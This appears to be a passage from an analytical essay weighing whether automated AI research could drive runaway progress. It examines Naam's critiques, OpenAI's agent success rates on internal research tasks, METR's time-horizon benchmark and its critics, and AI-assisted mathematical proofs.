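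The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They admit that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments and could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Developers don't have to test every idea at full size, because trends in small models often predict results in larger ones. AI might make small experiments more informative by designing them better.

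If near-frontier experiments do matter most, slower growth in training runs would help by letting a company do more of these experiments with the same research compute. When frontier runs grow fivefold a year and research compute grows 3.3-fold, a company can run a third fewer near-frontier experiments each year. If frontier runs stopped growing while research compute continued to grow, it could run more.

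Slower growth might also change what researchers look for. Many past gains increased with scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because developers expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget. If so, past dependence on scale overstates how much a halt in compute growth would hurt progress. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible. Two of the paper's authors wrote the note, so it isn't independent support.

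### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that even fully automated research would not lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he calls the estimate tentative and wants better data.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, if the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, each ECI point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over the same 16 points, effort would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

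Some of OpenAI's data fit the lower range. Naam notes that token use per researcher there rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. But the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research. A shortage of chips could limit it even if AI were very helpful, and researchers could learn more from better-chosen experiments.

Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but that was before METR's November report on Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. This doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's chips and staff were still growing. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes arguments on both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies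 that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from nearly useless to solving famous problems within a few years by very persistently pursuing easy gains that people had missed.

### How much parallel agents add

In October, Naam considered whether millions of AI agents doing research at once could overcome diminishing returns. He accepts that more agents finish many jobs faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems.

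Naam ranks the possible returns to adding agents from strong to weak. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows with an exponent of 0.1, doubling takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output, and with still weaker returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam thinks the best experiments with larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but that result alone doesn't show how much a smaller team would have achieved.

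Naam's ranking depends on what the vertical axis measures. If each tenfold increase in agents adds five ECI points, the return is logarithmic when measured in points. But a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, so five points are worth a 2.15-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in effective compute, the same result is a power law with an exponent of about 0.33, two steps above the weakest returns in his ranking. Scores measured as a percentage of problems solved have a different drawback, because they must flatten as they approach 100%.

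Changing the axis doesn't support the case for runaway progress, however. If $\beta$ is close to 1, progress accelerates only if the exponent on research returns exceeds about 1, and 0.33 is far below that.

A stronger objection is that research consists of many separate problems. Agents that add little when they all work on the same hard problem could still test thousands of separate improvements to data, optimizers and chip software. The relevant measure would then be how many useful improvements a team finds each month. Naam replies that self-sustaining progress will probably need conceptual breakthroughs, which parallel search is less likely to produce.

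Another reason for caution is that one of his charts extends his curves to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment. At that scale, small differences between curves that fit the data equally well become enormous. The models he criticizes have the same weakness, since economists have tested them mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year.

Naam is right to question Chan and colleagues' value of 1.4 for $\lambda$, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. But if $\lambda$ is lowered to 1 and $r$ stays the same, $\beta$ falls to about 0.72. Progress would still become ten times as fast under full automation, in about 23 months instead of 17. To prevent the acceleration,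 extra researchers would have to add so little that $r$ fell to 1 or below.

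## Whether test results overstate progress in real work

Most estimates of how fast AI is improving, including those behind forecasts of runaway progress, come from benchmarks. Critics argue that benchmark scores rise much faster than models become useful, so people who rely on AI at work see slower progress than the charts show. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018, language models were already beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

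Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* makes a similar complaint about GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI's launch materials left out a score for GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission doesn't show that the model did badly on GDPval. Records of real work are better evidence, and OpenAI began publishing them in September 2026.

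### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Between March and October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's coding agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

According to its September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. It did not time people doing the same tasks, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Such outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so the results may mostly reflect well-defined tasks. The November figures use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

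Success varied widely by type of work between August and mid-October:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Because of this variation, the overall rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring runs and writing serving code, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring then grew to 70% of requests, the rate would rise to 63%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also bias the figures downwards, if researchers give better agents harder work.

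Agents also often needed help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to the same report, OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These statements are compatible only because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

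A higher success rate can make an agent much more useful, because someone has to check its results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and failed attempts have to be redone by hand. At a 23% success rate, delegating the task wastes 19 minutes on average. At 46%, it saves 23 minutes. An agent can therefore improve for a long time without being worth using, then become useful quite quickly. If checking took two hours, the agent would need a success rate above 67% to save any time.

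### Naam's shorter time horizons

Naam makes the sharpest criticism of the charts in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that agents can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

He compares these with estimates based on ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% time horizon. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

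Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also suggests that good test results have not yet transformed the company's research. It found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer five hours and an expert 30 minutes would count as five hours at METR but perhaps as 30 minutes at OpenAI, so an AI that completed it would get a much longer time horizon from METR for the same work. Adjusting for a full tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google.

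Naam's main claim about what AI can do now still seems right. An agent that finishes fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on its own can't yet replace a researcher for a day, however long its time horizon on a benchmark.

### Has real work improved more slowly?

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. A growing gap matters more for the pace of progress than the gap itself.

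OpenAI's two task lengths allow a rough check. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever tasks become twice as long. The middles of OpenAI's ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting the same kind of curve through those two points for March and October gives these estimates:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
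|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The claim of slow growth depends heavily on the success rate. At an 80% success rate, growth is very slow, as Naam says. At 50%, it is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling that METR reports on its tests, and at 35% it is about the same.

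The 80% figures are also the least reliable in the table, because they require extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 24, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Naam had access to OpenAI's data on shorter tasks, so his estimate may be better. The close match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure and the table's figures are unadjusted.

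A high success rate is also a poor standard when some requests are impossible or badly worded. If 15% of tasks fail for these reasons, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon would then grow slowly even if models were improving fast on every task they could do. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody knows the true share of such tasks.

Comparing the odds of success avoids these extrapolations. Between March and October, the odds on OpenAI's real tasks rose 2.9-fold for two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The best ECI score usually rises about 8 points in seven months. By Epoch AI's formula, that would multiply the odds by about 1.9 on the machine-learning test WeirdML and 5.6 on ARC-AGI. The increases on OpenAI's tasks fall within that range, so these data don't show that performance on real work improved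 more slowly than benchmark scores.

### The design of METR's tests

METR's time horizon became famous because it seemed to express test results in units of real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's chart soon became an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

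In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the method is too weak to justify that influence. His first objection, which METR itself had raised, is that the tasks are unrealistically tidy. A computer scores every answer, so the tasks need clear goals and leave little room for judgment. The model doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, rarely has to manage scarce resources, and can usually recover from a mistake. Its environment also changes only when the model changes it.

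METR rated its tasks on 16 such signs of "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

He also doubts the human times. Of the original 170 tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, including nearly all those lasting between a minute and five hours. METR used 286 successful human attempts at those 97 tasks, or about three per task. It recruited most of the participants through its employees' professional contacts. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection had public solutions, which models could have memorized in training.

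Witkin adds that METR paid participants by the hour, which rewarded slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get $640 for finishing in six hours, including the success bonus, and $720 for finishing first in three. So fast workers had a reason to hurry, but someone with no chance of finishing first could still earn more by taking longer.

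These problems would affect the trend much less than the level. Suppose participants took twice as long as necessary on eight-hour tasks but worked at full speed on one-minute tasks. A measured increase from one minute to eight hours, or 8.9 doublings, would then really be 7.9 doublings, which is 11% fewer. The error could create a false exponential trend only if it kept growing rapidly as tasks became longer.

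Lee is more worried about noise near the top of the scale, where METR's test can't set a clear upper limit on the ability of a model that solves nearly every task. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 8 and 20 hours is almost five months of progress.

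Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. Lee expects the abilities researchers can measure to diverge further from the ones people care about, because the goals of long projects change and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

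#### METR's answers

METR accepts that models do worse on messy tasks. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance on messier and tidier tasks had improved at similar rates, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is METR's best reply to Witkin, because the trend can be right even if the tests make models look more capable than they are. Suppose that a model's horizon on real work is always $k$ times shorter than on tests:

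$$H_{\text{work}} = \frac{H_{\text{test}}}{k}$$

If $k$ stays constant, both horizons double in the same time, but the real-work horizon reaches each length later. With $k$ at 33 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 18 months. Naam accepts this logic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

If $k$ grows, test results overstate progress as well as ability. If the doubling times above are accurate (3.6 months on tests and 5.0 months at OpenAI), test horizons would grow tenfold a year and real ones 5.3-fold, so the ratio between them would nearly double each year. But growth of more than fivefold a year is still fast, so even a widening gap doesn't mean that real progress is slow.

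METR's finding on messy tasks came from models available in early 2025 and from tasks that a computer could score. Companies have since relied much more on RL, which favors easily checked tasks, so the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy work could have widened.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work. The results confirm that models' judgment lags behind their coding, but repeated tests of later models are needed to measure whether judgment also improves more slowly.

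### Problems without an answer key

Mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence that models have learned more than how to pass tests. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, open for about nine decades, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

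No model could have memorized these solutions, because nobody had found them. The problems were also far harder than anything on METR's original test, and experts had tried to solve them for generations. Models have become more useful in real work, at least for mathematicians.

After OpenAI upgraded its model, a burst of answers filled a single Slack thread, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The answers came faster than one would expect from a smooth chart. A gradual gain in ability can bring a sudden gain in results when problems that were just out of reach become solvable, and in that case tests can understate progress.

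Mathematics is still unusually favorable to AI because a statement stays the same while the model works on it, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines. Anyone could check it by computer, but it was far too long for a mathematician to read. Claude has since helped cut it to 76,000 lines.

Work without a formal check needs more caution. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results in October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. Lists of solved problems also leave out failures, so they give no success rate to compare with the 46% on OpenAI's research tasks.

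AI has also produced measurable gains in messier work. GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for users, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents had their lowest success rate in this area. Gains can still be large despite a low success rate when engineers can discard the failures and use one good change millions of times.

Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems had fewer attendees in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The sample is small, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model. But they were choosing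 between ways of working rather than comparing test scores, and their answers imply that they value two years of model progress more than an extra colleague.

### Adoption outside the AI companies

Progress can also feel slow to people whose employers have been slow to adopt AI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that use of Codex was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers sometimes have newer models than the public, but the study also found wide variation among outside users, who could all buy the same tool. Differences in habits, training and software must therefore explain much of the gap.

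Outside use is growing quickly. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and the share of individual users who had requested at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. But a request doesn't show that Codex completed the task, and people may attempt longer tasks because they have heard that agents can do them. OpenAI employees and paid contractors also wrote the study that reports these figures.

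Adoption can rise for years after a technology stops improving, as more companies learn to use it, and it can lag while the technology improves rapidly. Usage figures and weak economic results alone therefore cannot show how fast models are improving. The success rates inside OpenAI are more informative because nearly everyone there already uses agents. The main remaining explanations for the rise since March are better models, changes in the tasks people delegate, and growing skill at delegation.
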